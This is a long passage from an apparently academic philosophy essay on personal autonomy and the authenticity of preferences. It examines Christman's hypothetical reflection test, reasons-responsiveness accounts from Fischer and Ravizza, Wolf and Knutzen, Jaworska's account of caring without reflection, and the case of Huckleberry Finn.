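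Marilyn Friedman requires that the person actually reflect. On her account, someone acts autonomously when she acts on wants that she has endorsed in reflecting on herself. Reflection may end in wholehearted commitment to a desire, wholehearted repudiation of it, or a half-hearted response. An advantage of requiring actual reflection is that nobody has to guess what the person would have thought.

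The drawback is that many settled and admirable preferences have never been examined. A farmer who loves his valley but has never wondered why seems to deserve as much respect for that love as a neighbour who has written a memoir about it. Friedman can reply that reflection, on her account, need not be conscious or deliberate, and that people can attend to what they care about through emotion and imagination. The farmer then probably meets her condition. But if this kind of attention is enough, it is hard to find anyone who has not reflected, and her view differs less from Christman's. Friedman can still say that people reflect better or worse depending on their education and relationships, and that their autonomy varies accordingly.

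### Alone or with a sceptical friend

The lawyer who has spent thirty years in the profession his father chose has never reconsidered it, so Christman would judge his commitment by how he would respond if he did. Suppose he thought it over alone on several quiet evenings, remembering the pressure at eighteen, his father's pride and the cases he has won since. Suppose he then concluded that the choice was not really his at the time, but that it has turned out well enough and he has no wish to disown it.

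Suppose also that he would see the same history differently if he went over it with an old school friend who has always had her doubts. She would ask why he stopped painting in the month he enrolled, and why he tells his own children to choose for themselves. He would start to see his career as something his father did to him, feel trapped in it and want to leave. Both suppositions could be true of him on the same day.

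When the lawyer reflects alone, nobody else's opinion intrudes, but after thirty years in the job he has a strong motive to decide that the years were well spent. Christman himself cites psychological evidence that people resist information that unsettles their self-image. The friend supplies facts that the lawyer would have left out, and the test requires an adequate account of the history. But she has also chosen her facts. A fond colleague might have reminded him of the clients he had rescued, and left him more contented than before.

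Christman's ban on distorting factors doesn't help here, because he has in mind influences that guarantee a particular result, and neither solitude nor an argumentative friend does that. His examples are torture, intimidation, drugs that prevent concentration, and an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions.

Requiring reflection under a variety of conditions looks more promising, since it prevents a single bad mood from settling the matter, but it leaves open what to conclude when the results conflict. If rejection under any one condition disqualifies a preference, few preferences would qualify, because a clever enough sceptic could make most people feel estranged from most of their lives. If acceptance under any one condition is enough, almost every preference qualifies. Going by the majority would require deciding which of the endlessly many possible conditions to count.

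The friend's questions might also create the discontent they appear to uncover. Christman gives the example of a woman who announces at breakfast that she has been reconsidering her commitment to her partner. Even if she has decided to stay, the announcement may shake them both. Examining one's own commitment can weaken it in a similar way. Imagining the lawyer's reflection therefore cannot show whether the lawyer is already secretly unhappy or would become unhappy because of the conversation.

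It seems best to accept that the test has no answer for some preferences. The lawyer's career is his if he would accept it in almost any conversation and not his if he would disown it in almost any, but between these cases there may be no fact of the matter. A theory of authenticity can tolerate this, since people's relations to their own pasts are often unsettled. The result is more awkward if a preference's authority depends on the answer, because others still have to decide whose wishes to follow.

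### Idealised reflection and self-knowledge

We could avoid the conflict by specifying the best possible reflection, in which the lawyer is calm, has unlimited time and knows every relevant fact, including how his life as a painter would have gone. *Autonomy and Personal History* gives a reason not to go this far. Christman objects to the idea that a commitment is decisive when there are objectively good reasons for it, whatever the person knows or wants. He argues that this would separate autonomy from real people's decisions and judgements, and so lose the idea of self-government. A perfectly informed lawyer might give excellent advice, but he would be so unlike the actual man that his reaction would tell us little about what the actual man values.

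Quante presents the problem as a dilemma about whose standards govern the imagined reflection. If the standards come from the person's own psychology, any deep distortion there carries over into the reflection. If they are general standards about what people need and what is rational, the test neglects the individual and her biography, which Christman set out to respect. A modest idealisation that corrects for factual mistakes, exhaustion and fear may avoid the dilemma, since most people would themselves think these spoil their judgement. But it wouldn't settle the lawyer's case, because he was neither misinformed nor frightened in either reflection.

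The history must also be adequately described, which leaves a further choice about which description to use. The lawyer could learn only that his father pushed him, or he could also learn that fathers of that class and generation pushed nearly all their sons in this way and that the profession profited from it. Both descriptions are true, but he might be untroubled by the first and resent the second.

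Even when a preference's history is settled, people may not know themselves well enough to judge on reflection whether they accept it. Christman's own example is the hero of Thomas Hardy's *Jude the Obscure*, who is married to one woman and in love with his cousin Sue. When Jude reflects, under the influence of his Christian upbringing, he mistakes his feelings for a friend's concern, although he breaks into cold sweats at the thought of losing her. Reflection alienates him from the love that the rest of the novel shows to be most his own.

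In 1991 Christman dealt with hidden motives briefly, saying that someone who needs therapy to be able to reflect on her motives needs therapy to be autonomous. He later answered that the test does not require accurate self-knowledge. He distinguishes two reasons for letting people speak for themselves. One is that they know themselves best, which he concedes is often false. The other is that their values have a claim on them only if they embrace those values themselves, which nobody else can do for them. On this view, a person who misjudges her motives still has the right to say what she stands for, and she becomes responsible for the position she takes.

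This is a good argument for letting Jude speak for himself, but a weaker one for the claim that imagined reflection identifies which of his preferences are authentic. If Jude misdescribes his love as friendship, we learn nothing about the love from his acceptance of the friendship.

### The student who would accept the norm

Paul Benson's doubt about the beauty-conscious student is an objection to Christman's 1991 test in particular. She would probably not have resisted the norm about looks if she had watched herself acquire it. She was already coming to see herself in its terms, so it would have seemed obviously correct at each step. The 1991 test therefore counts her desire as autonomous, and so does Friedman's if she endorses the desire when she reflects.

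Christman's 2009 version gives him a partial answer. The test is now how the student would respond if she considered over some time how the fashion industry had shaped her standards, not whether a girl of twelve would have resisted. She excels in her studies and might be appalled. But she might also say that every standard of beauty comes from somewhere and that she likes this one, just as many people who know how advertising works still want what it sells.

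Christman could also point out that the woman in Benson's example regularly feels bad about herself, since his account of alienation includes emotion. But she feels bad about her hair and her body, which shows how firmly she holds the standard. To be alienated in Christman's sense, she would have to feel bad about caring so much, and Benson does not describe her as feeling that.

A third possibility is to count her upbringing as a distorting factor, like an education that severely limits the chance to raise questions. This fits a girl raised in a closed sect better than a college student with many friends and an active life. If an upbringing counts as distorting because it instills a norm deeply, then so should a happy childhood that instills kindness deeply. If it counts as distorting because the norm is false or oppressive, the test relies on a value judgment and is no longer content-neutral.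 Quante makes the related point that when excluding distorting factors gives the right verdict, the non-alienation condition no longer decides it.

Christman's remaining option is to accept that the student's preference is her own. *Autonomy and Personal History* argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices formed that way, and that it would be wrong to call her non-autonomous merely because she chose unusual means. This is persuasive for someone who asks a hypnotist to make her like vegetables, but it doesn't cover the student, who never chose to have the fashion industry form her tastes and whose present approval of them is itself in dispute.

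Still, accepting that the preference is the student's own damages her friend's case less than it first appears. The friend can keep her other complaints about the treatments and add that the industry treats women unjustly. She loses only the argument that the student does not really want the treatments, and with it the excuse for overriding the student. Those who find this inadequate usually turn to the student's capacity to assess the norm, or to what she thinks of her own worth.

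### Speaking for oneself in politics

Christman wants the test for a political purpose. He belongs to the liberal tradition that considers state power legitimate only if citizens can endorse it, and he opposes perfectionism, which he defines as the view that values can be valid for a person independently of her own judgement. He therefore denies that holding traditional or authoritarian values, such as a military code of unconditional obedience, by itself makes a person non-autonomous. In his view, people who hold such values must be able to speak for themselves.

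The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews argues that the hypothetical test fits badly with this aim. If a citizen's commitments count because she would accept them on reflection, other people can in principle work out whether she would. Since she has not actually reflected, her own word has no special standing. The reviewer sees some of the perfectionism that Christman rejects in this view, and proposes that citizens should have authority over their values only if they have actually reflected on them to some minimal degree.

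Christman's distinction between knowing oneself and speaking for oneself helps with part of the objection, since citizens could have the right to speak whether or not they would be good judges of their own minds. But then the right no longer depends on the hypothetical test. If it did, somebody would have to apply the test, and the problem would return. The reviewer's proposal has its own difficulty, because it would take political standing away from people who have never examined their lives, and somebody would have to decide who those people are.

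Quante thinks that philosophers should stop looking for a complete list of conditions for autonomy and should presume that adults are autonomous until someone gives a sufficient reason for doubt in the particular case. The student would then not have to show that her preference survives reflection. Her friend would have to give a specific reason for doubt, and Quante's proposal leaves open whether a norm that most of her classmates share could be one.

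## Responsiveness to reasons and the skills of self-government

One reason to doubt that the student's preference is her own would be that she could not see anything as counting against it. Suppose the beauty treatments damaged her skin, put her in debt and changed nothing about how other people treated her, and she still saw no reason to stop. She might reason well from the premise that her worth depends on her looks, but she would be unable to see anything wrong with the premise.

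Philosophers who tie autonomy to good thinking disagree about whether this would be a failure of autonomy. Christman and Alfred Mele defend what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on personal autonomy calls responsiveness to reasoning. On this view, a person governs herself if she can work out what follows from her own beliefs and desires and adjust her motives to fit, even if she is wrong about what she has reason to do. Wolf, Fischer and Ravizza defend what the entry calls responsiveness to reasons, which also requires her to be able to recognise what really counts for and against a preference, and to act on it.

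Responsiveness to reasoning already explains much of what is wrong with indoctrination, since a school that destroyed its pupils' ability to question their own attitudes would be governing them in their place. One argument for requiring more concerns what a person authorises. If a patient agrees to an injection because she thinks it is a vaccine, and the doctor gives her a sedative, she has in one sense not agreed to the sedative. The encyclopedia entry extends this point to anyone who generally wants to do only what she has good reason to do. On this argument, she has not really authorised an action if she misses a decisive reason against it.

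Responsiveness to reasons also offers a principled explanation of why hypnosis should disqualify a desire when education does not, a question that Dworkin's procedural independence left open. On this view, an influence undermines autonomy when it makes someone's thinking insensitive to reasons. The hypnotised woman might hand over her savings even after learning that the hypnotist was a fraud and that she could no longer pay her rent. Someone whose parents taught her to be generous would normally stop giving in those circumstances.

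### Fischer and Ravizza's account

The best-known detailed account of responsiveness to reasons is a theory of moral responsibility. In *Precis of Responsibility and Control*, Fischer and Ravizza (2000) start from the idea that responsibility is linked to control, and they distinguish two kinds of control. Regulative control includes the power to do otherwise. They argue that responsibility requires only guidance control, which does not include that power.

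Fischer and Ravizza rely on a type of case that Frankfurt invented. Suppose a scientist has secretly put a device in a voter's brain that will make him vote for the governor if he shows any sign of choosing her rival. The voter chooses the governor for his own reasons, and the device never switches on. He could not have voted for the rival, yet he seems as responsible for his vote as anybody else. Fischer and Ravizza therefore look at the process that actually produced the choice, which they call the mechanism. Here the mechanism is the voter's ordinary deliberation, and the device plays no part in it.

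A person has guidance control when her action comes from a mechanism that is her own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the two parts of this responsiveness:

- **Receptivity** is the ability to recognise reasons, and it must be regular. There must be possible situations in which the same kind of mechanism operates, the person has sufficient reason to act differently, and she recognises that reason. These situations must form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons must be moral ones.
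- **Reactivity** is the ability to turn reasons into choices and actions, and it need only be weak. There must be at least one possible situation in which the same kind of mechanism operates and she recognises a sufficient reason to act differently and acts differently for that reason.

The condition about patterns excludes people who recognise reasons erratically. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who pays $50 for a concert ticket and would see that $5 million was too much, but not that $6 million was. Unless she can explain this, recognising that $5 million is too much does not show that she understands reasons about money.

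The mechanism must also be her own, which for Fischer and Ravizza means that she has taken responsibility for it. She must have come to see herself as the agent of what it produces and as a fair target of praise, blame, gratitude and resentment, and she must base this view on evidence. Her history therefore matters. If a hypnotist gave her a new way of making decisions last night, she has not taken responsibility for it, however well it responds to reasons.

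Fischer and Ravizza developed their account to explain when people deserve praise or blame, so using it to decide which preferences deserve deference extends it beyond its purpose. In *What Moral Responsibility is Not*, Fischer holds that autonomy and responsibility both involve identifying with the sources of one's actions, but that autonomy requires a more robust identification. A preference might therefore meet the conditions for responsibility but not those for autonomy.

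### Two people who want a dangerous job

Suppose Ruth and Daniel have each decided, after some thought, to take a job repairing pipelines on the seabed. The table lists five changes to the facts and how each person would respond. Assume each change would give them sufficient reason to refuse the job.

| Change in the facts | Ruth | Daniel |
|---|---|---|
| The pay falls to that of a safe job on land | Sees the reason and refuses | Sees the reason and takes the job |
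| The risk of serious injury is ten times higher | Sees the reason and takes the job | Sees the reason and takes the job |
| A partner falls ill and needs care at home | Sees the reason and refuses | Sees the reason and takes the job |
| Another firm offers safer work for more money | Sees the reason and refuses | Sees the reason and takes the job |
| The recruiter turns out to have lied about the length of the contract | Sees no reason to refuse | Sees no reason to refuse |

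Ruth and Daniel are equally receptive, since each recognises four of the five reasons, and the partner's illness supplies a moral one. In a passage that Todd and Tognazzini quote, Fischer and Ravizza write that everyone makes some mistakes and that the amount of regularity to require is "a matter of judgment". Four out of five seems enough, but nothing in the account explains why three would be too few. The score also depends on how we count the reasons. If we split pay into wages, pension and sick leave, Ruth and Daniel recognise six out of seven, though nothing about their minds has changed.

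Ruth is reactive as well, because she would act on three of the reasons she recognises. If her preference is also her own in Fischer and Ravizza's sense, she has the control that responsibility requires. She can still be criticised for ignoring the higher risk of injury.

Daniel's case depends on facts that the table leaves out. He would act on none of the four reasons he recognises, but weak reactivity requires only one possible situation in which he would act on such a reason. If he would turn the job down on hearing that the last three divers had died, he meets this requirement and, like Ruth, has guidance control. He fails only if no reason would ever get him to refuse. His preference would then resemble an addiction, since he could see everything wrong with it and still be unable to give it up.

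It seems arbitrary for so much to depend on whether there is one such situation or none. Fischer and Ravizza defend the rule by claiming that reactivity is "all of a piece", so that someone who can act on one reason can act on any. On this view, Daniel's refusal after the three deaths would show that he could also have refused when his partner fell ill. We sometimes judge people this way, as when a man says he can't get up before nine but does so whenever he has a flight to catch, and we conclude that he could get up for work. But a woman with a severe fear of heights might cross a high bridge to save her child and still be unable to cross it to post a letter. Many philosophers have rejected the claim for such reasons, and according to Todd and Tognazzini, Fischer later argued that the theory could survive without it.

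The account also needs a way to tell when the same kind of mechanism is operating. When Ruth's partner falls ill, she may decide in grief and panic instead of calmly comparing careers. If that is a different mechanism, we learn nothing from her refusal about the one that led her to choose the job. If it is the same mechanism, we have described it broadly enough to include nearly any state she might be in. Instead of a yes or a no, it is more natural to conclude that Ruth has considerably more control over her preference than Daniel does, but a friend deciding whether to interfere would still have to judge how much control is enough.

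A blind spot can matter even when someone is otherwise very responsive to reasons. Todd and Tognazzini describe Tony, who recognises everyone's pain as a reason not to slap them, except one person's. When he slaps that person, he seems not to be responsible, although his mechanism is generally receptive. Todd and Tognazzini consider requiring that someone who recognises one reason of a given type can recognise every reason of that type, but a person could be blind to an entire type. Another solution is to require that the person be able to recognise the reason that actually applies. If the recruiter lied to Ruth, her good sense about pay and illness doesn't help her, because she cannot see the reason against taking the job. A recruiter who knew about this blind spot could exploit it without weakening her thinking.

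### JoJo and normative competence

Fischer and Ravizza require a person to recognise some moral reasons. Susan Wolf argues that the person must be able to tell right from wrong. Her best-known example, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on feminist perspectives, is JoJo, the son of a sadistic tyrant who raised him to admire his father's values and share his desires. As an adult, JoJo is wholeheartedly cruel. He passes Frankfurt's test because he has the desires he wants to have. He would probably pass Christman's too, since learning how his father formed him would hardly alienate him from his father's values.

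Wolf concludes that JoJo is neither free nor morally responsible, because his upbringing destroyed his capacity to recognise that what he does is wrong. She thinks it unclear whether anyone with such a childhood could have turned out differently. On her view, someone with an ordinary upbringing who could see that cruelty was wrong but chose it anyway could be free and responsible, so the content of JoJo's values is not what makes him unfree.

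In his early work, Paul Benson proposed a similar requirement that did not depend on objective morality. He called it normative competence, and defined it as the abilities to be aware of the standards that apply to one's conduct, appreciate them, and use them to assess what one might do. The standards come from the people and institutions in a person's life, including her friends, family, workplace and neighbourhood. For Benson, these abilities matter because they allow a person's actions to reveal who she is, to herself and to others who might judge her.

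Because the standards are local, a person can be normatively competent by mastering oppressive ones. Benson recognised that if the prevailing norms deny women's dignity, a woman who learns to apply them well seems to be working against herself. He suggested that members of oppressed groups develop alternative norms together, for instance through consciousness-raising, in which women meet to compare their experiences. But the student is already very competent at applying the fashion industry's norms to herself. Saying that she lacks normative competence requires some other standard, and the encyclopedia entry raises the question of where that standard could come from on Benson's account.

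### Meyers on the skills of self-government

Meyers uses the term "autonomy competency" for the ability to use skills of self-discovery, self-definition and self-direction. These skills let people find out what they want and act on it, whether or not their values are correct. She distinguishes doing what one wants from doing what one really wants. In her view, the authentic self is the changing set of attributes that emerges as a person exercises these skills, rather than a finished self that is already there to be found.

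People can therefore be skilled at one part of self-government and poor at another. Meyers suggests that Western societies encourage women to be emotionally receptive and perceptive, which helps them discover what they feel but hinders them in defining and directing themselves. She thinks Western men tend to have the opposite pattern. On this view, a woman may know that she is unhappy in her work but lack the practice in making and defending plans that would let her change it.

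Ruth's case illustrates Meyers's distinction between episodic autonomy, which concerns particular decisions, and programmatic autonomy, which concerns the direction of a life. All five changes in the table concern a particular job, and she responds sensibly to most of them. But if everyone in her family has worked at sea, she may never have considered any other kind of work. Fischer and Ravizza's test would not detect this unless the situations it covers included reasons to choose a different career.

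Someone who doubts a friend's preference can try to strengthen the friend's skills without first deciding whether the preference is mistaken. Meyers discusses education programmes in communities that practise female genital cutting. One encouraged women to explore their feelings about their sexuality, and another to empathise with women who had become infected and with families whose girls had died. A third asked them to imagine the lives of women who shared their religion but belonged to different cultures. Meyers thinks some women who accept the practice do so autonomously, but that such programmes increase women's autonomy by having them use introspection and imagination.

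These programmes are not entirely neutral, since their designers chose what the women would imagine. Like the sceptical friend who questioned the lawyer about his career, they may bring out existing doubts or create new ones. Still, a woman who could not imagine any different life would be less able to choose her own, whichever life she ended up preferring.

Skills belong to people, however, and the question is often whether a single preference is someone's own. A highly skilled person can have a desire she has never examined, as the student might if she applied her intelligence to everything except her appearance. With Meyers's theory, it is therefore easier to tell which people are most likely to have preferences of their own than to tell which preferences those are.

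### Knutzen's case against formal views

Most recent theories of autonomy are formal in the sense Knutzen uses in *The Trouble with Formal Views of Autonomy* (2020). They are content-neutral and exclude background requirements with values built into them, such as self-respect or an ability to appreciate genuine reasons. Knutzen defends what he calls the normative-capacity view, on which autonomy requires the ability to recognise and respond to the reasons that bear on a choice. In his dissertation, *A Reason-First Approach to Personal Autonomy* (2020), he gives this ability priority over authenticity.

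Knutzen's main argument rests on the claim that people's protection against paternalism depends partly on their responsibility for their choices. John Stuart Mill described a man about to cross a bridge without knowing that it is unsafe. It is easier to justify stopping him than stopping a man who knows the danger and wants to cross anyway. Knutzen explains this difference by saying that the ignorant man is less responsible for his choice. A formal test can show that a choice expresses who someone is. But if that person cannot see what makes one choice better than another, Knutzen thinks she resembles a blindfolded person throwing darts, and that it is hard to see why others should leave her to bear the consequences.

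Knutzen also asks readers to imagine a precocious seven-year-old who wants to do something dangerous. He expects them to agree that she would have a stronger claim to go ahead if she were sensitive to the considerations for and against the activity than if she had a settled outlook of her own. This seems right about the child, but it is weaker evidence about adults, because a seven-year-old's outlook will probably change within a few years, while an adult may have lived by hers for decades and built a life around it.

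Knutzen also compares ignorance of facts with ignorance of values. Someone who smokes without knowing that it is dangerous is less autonomous in smoking than someone who knows. Knutzen asks why the same should not be true of a smoker who knows the risk but has no idea what is good for her or why the risk gives her a reason to stop. Knutzen thinks formal theorists need to justify treating the two kinds of ignorance differently. Suzy Killmister, for example, holds that false factual beliefs tend to impair autonomy and that false values do not.

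Treating factual mistakes differently from mistakes about values may be justified. In an example from Michael McKenna that Knutzen discusses, Tal gives his sick friend Daphne medicine from a mislabelled bottle and poisons her. Tal wanted to help, so his factual mistake defeated his aim. A mistake about values need not defeat any aim, because it may be a mistake about which aims to have. For example, a smoker who does not care about her health gets what she wants by smoking.

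This justification works less well for people who want their aims to be worth having, as most people presumably do. If the student wants to spend her money on what matters, and not merely on what she thinks matters, then an error about the importance of looks frustrates one of her aims. The same is true of JoJo if he would be horrified to discover that cruelty is wrong. If he would not care, his mistake frustrates none of his aims, and the claim that he fails to govern himself has to rest entirely on his being wrong. The case for counting errors of value is therefore strongest when the person cares about avoiding them.

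### Whose reasons count

Testing whether someone responds to reasons requires deciding what the reasons are. Wolf relies on objective moral reasons, whose existence is controversial, and Benson relies on local standards, which may be oppressive. Even people who agree that there are objective reasons disagree about what they are, so a theorist could classify anyone who disagreed with her as unresponsive.

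The test covers a wide range of reasons, so it does not require agreement on all of them. Almost anyone would accept that a partner's illness or a much better offer counts against taking a dangerous job. Disputed reasons matter less when someone clearly recognises many undisputed ones. Failing to recognise a reason is also different from giving it little weight. A mountaineer may understand the risk of death as well as her doctor does and still think the climb worth it. A cautious person could easily make the mistake of thinking she does not recognise the reasons against climbing, and clinicians who assess a patient's ability to consent to treatment have to avoid the same error.

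The student is harder to assess because the reason in dispute is central to her case. She may recognise reasons about debt, health and time, but her friend doubts whether she can recognise that her worth does not depend on her looks. Only someone who already believes that her worth does not depend on her looks can count her failure to recognise it as a defect. That belief is safe enough to assume, but it is a value judgement, and a defender of the test should admit to making it.

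### Governing oneself and getting it right

Content-neutral theorists worry that on these views only people who choose well would be autonomous. Benson replies that the views require only a capacity, which people may use badly. Ruth can recognise the higher risk of injury, ignore it and still be autonomous.

If only the capacity to respond to reasons matters, it is less clear why autonomy is worth promoting, since an unused capacity seems to be worth little. Knutzen offers two replies. The first is that the capacity is a valuable opportunity because it lets people be responsible for their lives, and opportunities can be worth having even when wasted. The second, which draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher T. H. Green, is that autonomy includes two ideals, being able to respond to reasons and actually responding well. Others must respect the choices of anyone who has the ability, but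 esteem those who use it well. The first reply seems preferable. Treating good choices as part of autonomy invites the confusion that content-neutral theorists feared, and we can admire people for choosing well without saying they are more autonomous.

Christman raises a political version of the worry. If autonomy depends on competence, people's protection against paternalism might vary with their competence, and governments might take on the task of steering citizens towards correct values. Knutzen answers that a threshold of competence, which could be low, would protect everyone above it equally. But he accepts that if most adults usually fell below it, much more paternalism would be justified in principle than liberal societies now allow.

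It is also hard in practice to tell someone who cannot see a reason from someone who can see it but ignores it. We judge people's capacities largely by what they do, so worse choices look like stronger evidence of incapacity. Even if a theory clearly distinguishes capacity from correct choice, people applying it can still deny autonomy to those whose choices they find appalling.

### Responsibility and autonomy

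The remaining objection is that JoJo's case may show something about blame but nothing about self-government. His upbringing plausibly excuses him, at least in part. But he acts on values he holds wholeheartedly, and excusing him does not imply that his acts are not his own. The encyclopedia entry on feminist perspectives reports that Benson revised his early account to keep responsibility and autonomy separate.

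Knutzen replies that two concepts can be distinct and still closely connected. He regards responsible agency as necessary but not sufficient for autonomy. If people's protection against paternalism depends on their being responsible, a theory of autonomy meant to explain this protection must include responsibility.

This is convincing about choices that mainly affect the person who makes them, but those choices do not require the capacity JoJo lacks. Suppose he refuses a knee operation because he fears the anaesthetic more than he minds the limp. His inability to see that cruelty is wrong has no bearing on the decision, and if he understands the risks and benefits, his doctor should respect his refusal. Nobody has to defer to his wish to torture prisoners, but the harm to the prisoners is reason enough for that, and we need not first decide whether the wish is really his.

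Responsiveness to reasons is therefore most useful as a test of a particular preference when it concerns the reasons that bear on that preference. For Ruth, these are reasons about money, danger, her family and the kind of working life she wants. For the student, they include reasons about her own worth, and her friend's doubt remains reasonable even if the student thinks clearly about everything else.

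## Caring about something without having reflected on it

Imagine Irene, a retired teacher with moderate dementia, who has grown fond of the cat at her care home. She saves it part of her lunch, worries when it stays out after dark and cheers up when it comes in. She could not follow a question about how she came to feel this way, or about whether she wants the feeling to influence what she does. Yet her fondness for the cat seems as much her own as anyone else's fondness is theirs.

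Most of the tests considered so far exclude Irene. Frankfurt's requires a desire about a desire, and Christman's requires a general capacity for critical reflection, which she has lost. If we imagined how she would respond with that capacity restored, we would mostly learn about the woman she was ten years ago. These tests also exclude young children, who lack the same capacity.

Defenders can reply that these are theories of autonomy and that Irene is not autonomous. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why her fondness for the cat seems to belong to her in a way that an unwilling addict's craving does not.

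### Jaworska's account

In *Caring and Internality* (2007), Jaworska argues that caring cannot depend on reflection, because young children and Alzheimer's patients can care about things. She makes the same claim about internality. A desire is internal when it belongs to the person rather than merely occurring in her.

On this account, caring about something means having a structured set of emotions, emotional tendencies and desires that respond reliably, over time, to how that thing is doing. Irene worries when the cat is missing, feels relieved when it returns, wants to feed it and would grieve if it died. Together these reactions amount to treating the cat as important. Delight in a visiting dog for one afternoon would not count as caring about it.

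Irene can have these emotions without reflecting on them, because they are about the cat. To worry, she has to notice that it is dark and the cat is out, but she doesn't have to notice that she is worrying or have an opinion about her worry.

Jaworska also holds that caring doesn't require evaluation. This is harder to accept, because treating something as important sounds like judging it to be good, but a thing can matter to someone who has no view about whether it should. A small child who is desperate about a lost toy rabbit has not concluded that the rabbit is worth the distress. What adults care about can also differ from what they judge they should care about. In *Freedom of the Heart*, Helm describes a spurned parent who wishes he cared less about his child, but who may care just as much despite his doubts. Helm also describes Martin, an executive who realises that he is missing his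 children's lives and judges that he should care more, but feels no great loss.

*Five Theses About Caring* defends the opposite view, that to care is to value, while agreeing that animals can care. Part of this disagreement may be verbal. Helm thinks that emotions themselves evaluate their objects, so in his sense Irene evaluates the cat whenever she worries about it, even if she makes no judgement that she could state or defend.

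Jaworska must also show that Irene's caring is internal to her. Sripada (2015), in *Self-expression*, summarises her argument, which has three premises:

1. A person remains the same person over time because of continuities and connections among her mental states, an idea that goes back to John Locke.
2. Cares help to sustain these connections. When Irene puts food aside at noon, worries at dusk and feels relieved at bedtime, she is following the fortunes of one cat.
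3. Any attitude that plays this role belongs to the person in the way that makes it part of her deep self, meaning the attitudes that are fundamental to who she is.

The third premise comes from Bratman, who used it to explain the authority of a person's policies, and Jaworska extends it to emotions. It is the easiest premise to doubt, because a forty-year grudge also connects the parts of a life, and the person who bears it may think it ruined her life. Jaworska can answer that the grudge is part of who this person has been, whatever the person now thinks of it, because her argument concerns what is in fact internal to a person rather than what the person regards as internal.

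So people can be wrong about what they care about. Sripada suggests that the man with the puritan upbringing may think he cares about sexual propriety when he really cares about pleasing his family and church. The beauty-conscious student could be making a similar mistake. Sripada holds that people never care about something merely as a means to something else, so her friend could ask whether having the right look would still matter to her if it didn't affect how anyone treated her. If it wouldn't, she cares about acceptance and wants the treatments only as a way to get it.

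### Frankfurt and Helm on caring

Frankfurt also came to give caring a central place. In a 2006 passage that Sripada quotes, Frankfurt writes that when we care about something, we "want to go on wanting it", at least until we reach the goal. We feel that we have lapsed if we neglect the desire, and we tend to take steps to refresh it if it fades. Sripada illustrates the idea with a pill that would erase one of a person's cares. Someone who merely fancies a snack might not mind losing that desire, but it would be strange to be indifferent to losing a care.

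Frankfurt holds that caring about something includes a desire about one's own desires, while Jaworska thinks caring does not require one. A child who heard that a pill would stop her loving her rabbit might well refuse it, but perhaps only because nobody would then look after the rabbit. Wanting to go on caring therefore looks like a sign of caring in people who can think about their own desires, not a part of caring itself. Sripada keeps wanting to go on caring as a condition of caring, but still attributes cares to young children and to a partially senile woman who enjoys helping to prepare the family meal. He can do both only if a fairly primitive resistance to losing something counts as wanting to go on caring about it.

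Helm objects that even a wholehearted higher-order desire is not enough for caring. Someone might want to help the victims of a distant famine, want that desire to move her and have no reservations about it, and still not care about them.

Helm's account relies on a rational pattern in a person's emotions and desires. If Irene fears for the missing cat, she ought to feel relieved when it turns up, and if she consistently didn't, we would doubt that the cat was what she feared for. The pattern also determines which emotions belong to what Helm calls a person's heart, since an emotion that fits no such pattern is external to it. Jaworska draws on this account to explain how so many different reactions can make up one attitude.

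But Helm distinguishes caring from identification. Dogs and cats care about things, but he calls them emotional wantons because they cannot be concerned with what they care about. Persons can also value things, which involves caring that they care, out of a sense of what kind of person it is worth being. Helm thinks identification is closer to valuing, because a person who identifies with a desire puts herself at stake. On his view, Irene's fondness could be internal to her heart without her identifying with it.

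Helm thinks that valuing need not involve deliberation either, because it can consist in a pattern of emotions such as pride and shame. If Irene is proud of looking after the cat and ashamed when she forgets to feed it, she may value caring for it, even though she would fail any test that requires critical reflection.

### Huckleberry Finn

People sometimes act on what they care about against their own considered judgment. The standard example comes from Mark Twain's *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, and philosophers have discussed it since Jonathan Bennett's *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*. Huck, a white boy, is travelling down the Mississippi on a raft with Jim, who has escaped from slavery. Huck believes that helping Jim is stealing from Jim's owner, and he resolves to turn him in. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck finds he can't do it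 and says the man is white. Afterwards he feels he has done wrong.

Bennett thinks that Huck's sympathy overrides his bad morality. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly argues instead that Huck's time with Jim has led him to perceive Jim as a person like himself, although he never draws that conclusion. She calls his act inverse akrasia, which means doing the right thing against one's own best judgement. She thinks he deserves praise because he responds to Jim's personhood, which is what makes the act right. He would deserve none if he had acted on a reflex, such as the human fondness for animals with big eyes.

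Huck absorbed his judgement from a slave-owning society, but his friendship with Jim also has causes outside him, so outside influence alone does not explain why his lie to the slave hunters would be more his own than the judgement he reached by deliberating. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, explain the difference by integration. They reject the idea that reason or higher-order desire is a person's real self. On their view, an action expresses someone to the degree that the beliefs and desires behind it are deep and do not conflict with her other deep attitudes. If Huck's regard for Jim shapes how he talks to him, apologises to him and worries about him, and his belief about stealing is little more than a lesson he has learned, the lie expresses more of him than acting on that belief would.

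Readers may also prefer this verdict because they approve of the lie. A 2015 post on the Oxford University Press blog discusses the possibility that people assume everyone has a good true self, though its author is puzzled that the evidence supports this in only some comparisons of praise and blame. Reversing the case is a useful check. Arpaly mentions people with liberal opinions who cross the road when they see someone of another race. If their prejudice is deep and their liberalism is only talk, integration implies that crossing the road is the more revealing act. Anyone who accepts this verdict about Huck but not about them is probably responding to the goodness of his act.

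The novel also supports Arpaly less than her summary suggests. Clarke (2020), in *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, points to its last part, where Huck helps Tom Sawyer keep Jim locked up for three weeks as a game. They hide metal in Jim's food, which damages his teeth, and fill his cabin with rats and snakes. Huck shows no concern. He never doubts that slavery is acceptable, and he sympathises with the unknown man who owns Jim's children. Clarke thinks that on the raft Huck may have sensed only that Jim deserved somewhat better treatment than slaves usually got. This explains the lie as well as Arpaly's account does. It also suggests that Huck's racism is not shallow. If so, integration no longer clearly favours the lie over the judgement.

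Rudy-Hiller, in *Inverse enkrasia and the real self*, imagines a Huck who has the same feelings for Jim but overcomes them and turns him in. This Huck seems blameworthy, even though his act expresses a borrowed judgement and none of his cares. Rudy-Hiller concludes that responsibility doesn't depend on expressing a real self. If so, the praise Twain's Huck deserves is weak evidence that his lie expresses what is deepest in him. The lie could still be more his own than his judgement was, but the argument for this must rest on how his attitudes fit together.

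### Obsession and attachment to an abuser

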